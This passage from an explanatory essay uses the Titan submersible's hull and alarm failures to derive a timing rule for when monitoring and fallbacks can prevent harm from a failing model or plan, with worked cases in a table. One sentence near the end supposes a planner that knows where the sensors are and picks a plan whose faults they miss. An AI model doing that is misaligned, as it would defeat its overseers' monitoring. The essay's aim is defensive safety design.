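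The board's final report, NTSB (2025), lists OceanGate's flawed analysis of these data among the safety issues. Popular Science's *OceanGate’s ‘Titan’ went on 7 dives with a damaged hull before implosion* quotes its findings. Layers of the carbon fibre had probably separated at the end of dive 80, and the hull suffered more damage of unknown origin after dive 82. On dive 88, part of the weakened hull buckled. The NTSB concluded that, because of the flawed analysis, the company did not realise after dive 80 that it needed to take the hull out of service immediately.

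The US Coast Guard's experts could not trace the failure to a single part. According to The Maritime Executive, they thought it probably started in either a glued joint at the forward dome or the carbon fibre nearby.

OceanGate had plenty of time to act on the strain gauge readings, and the safe response was not to dive. But it seems to have lacked a reliable way to tell from the readings when to stop. It could have set a rule to compare the strain at each depth with the strain on earlier dives, and to ground the submersible if the difference exceeded a set amount. As with staged tests, the company would have had to choose that amount in advance.

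The acoustic system had a much harder task. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that nobody had tested whether it would consistently give enough warning, and that it did not work as intended on the last dive. Titan would have taken about 3 hours and 13 minutes to surface from its last known depth of 3,355 metres. At that average speed, ten minutes of climbing would have reduced the pressure by only about 5 per cent.

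Near the end, the crew reported in a message that they had dropped both weights, higher above the seabed than the procedures called for. The hull failed about five seconds after the message appeared on the support ship's computer. If an alarm prompted them to drop the weights, it came far too late.

### Which plans can rely on monitoring

Suppose a model starts to fail at time zero. The monitor raises the alarm after a detection time D, and the fallback needs a further time F to make the system safe. Harm becomes irreversible at time H. The fallback finishes at time D + F, so monitoring can prevent the harm only if

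D + F < H

The verifier should use the longest plausible D and F and the shortest plausible H. Suppose the error grows at rate r, the monitor can detect it once it exceeds δ, and checks are s seconds apart. Then D is at most δ/r + s. For the vehicle that slows at 4 m/s², this bound is 0.2/1 + 0.1, or 0.3 seconds.

The checker needs to calculate H from physics that still holds, because it can't take H from the failed model. For example, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s can't reach a wall 50 metres away in less than 2.5 seconds unless it speeds up, even if its brakes fail.

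The table applies the rule to several cases. The reaction's heating rate, 1,300 degrees per minute, is the highest that investigators measured in tests of T2 Laboratories' recipe. The other figures for the reaction are invented. For the vehicle, H allows for braking at 3 m/s².

| Case | D | F | H | Can monitoring prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle first brakes 50 metres from a wall | 0.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds | 3.3 seconds | No |
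| Vehicle tests its brakes 100 metres from the wall | 0.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds | Never, because it stops after 67 metres | Yes |
| Reaction that bursts its vessel after heating by 200 degrees | 4 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds | No |
| Titan's acoustic alarm at 3,355 metres | Unknown | 3 hours 13 minutes | Unknown | Nobody had shown that it could |
| Titan's strain data after dive 80 | A few dives | None, if it stays ashore | 11 months | Yes, if someone acts on the data |

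An error that takes a long time to detect often takes a long time to cause harm, so slow drift is not necessarily dangerous. The dangerous cases are those in which a problem builds up slowly and then causes a sudden failure, as happened with Titan's hull. In those cases the monitor has to detect the build-up, because the final failure leaves no time for a fallback.

Meeting the timing rule is not enough if the sensors don't measure the quantity that is going wrong. The reaction in the robot arm's flask doesn't affect the arm's movements, so a monitor that measured only those movements would have an infinite D. A planner that knew where the sensors were could also choose a plan whose problems the sensors wouldn't detect until it was too late.

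The verifier should therefore require a list of the monitored assumptions before approving a plan that relies on monitoring. Each entry should include a sensor, a threshold, a fallback that works even if the assumption is false, and evidence for D, F and H. The fallback should start automatically when there is no time for people to discuss the alarm.

A plan that fails the timing rule can sometimes pass after a redesign. Going more slowly increases H, more frequent checks reduce D, and keeping the fallback ready reduces F. But no redesign of the monitor will help with an irreversible step, such as releasing a new chemical into a river, so the evidence that the chemical is safe has to come first.
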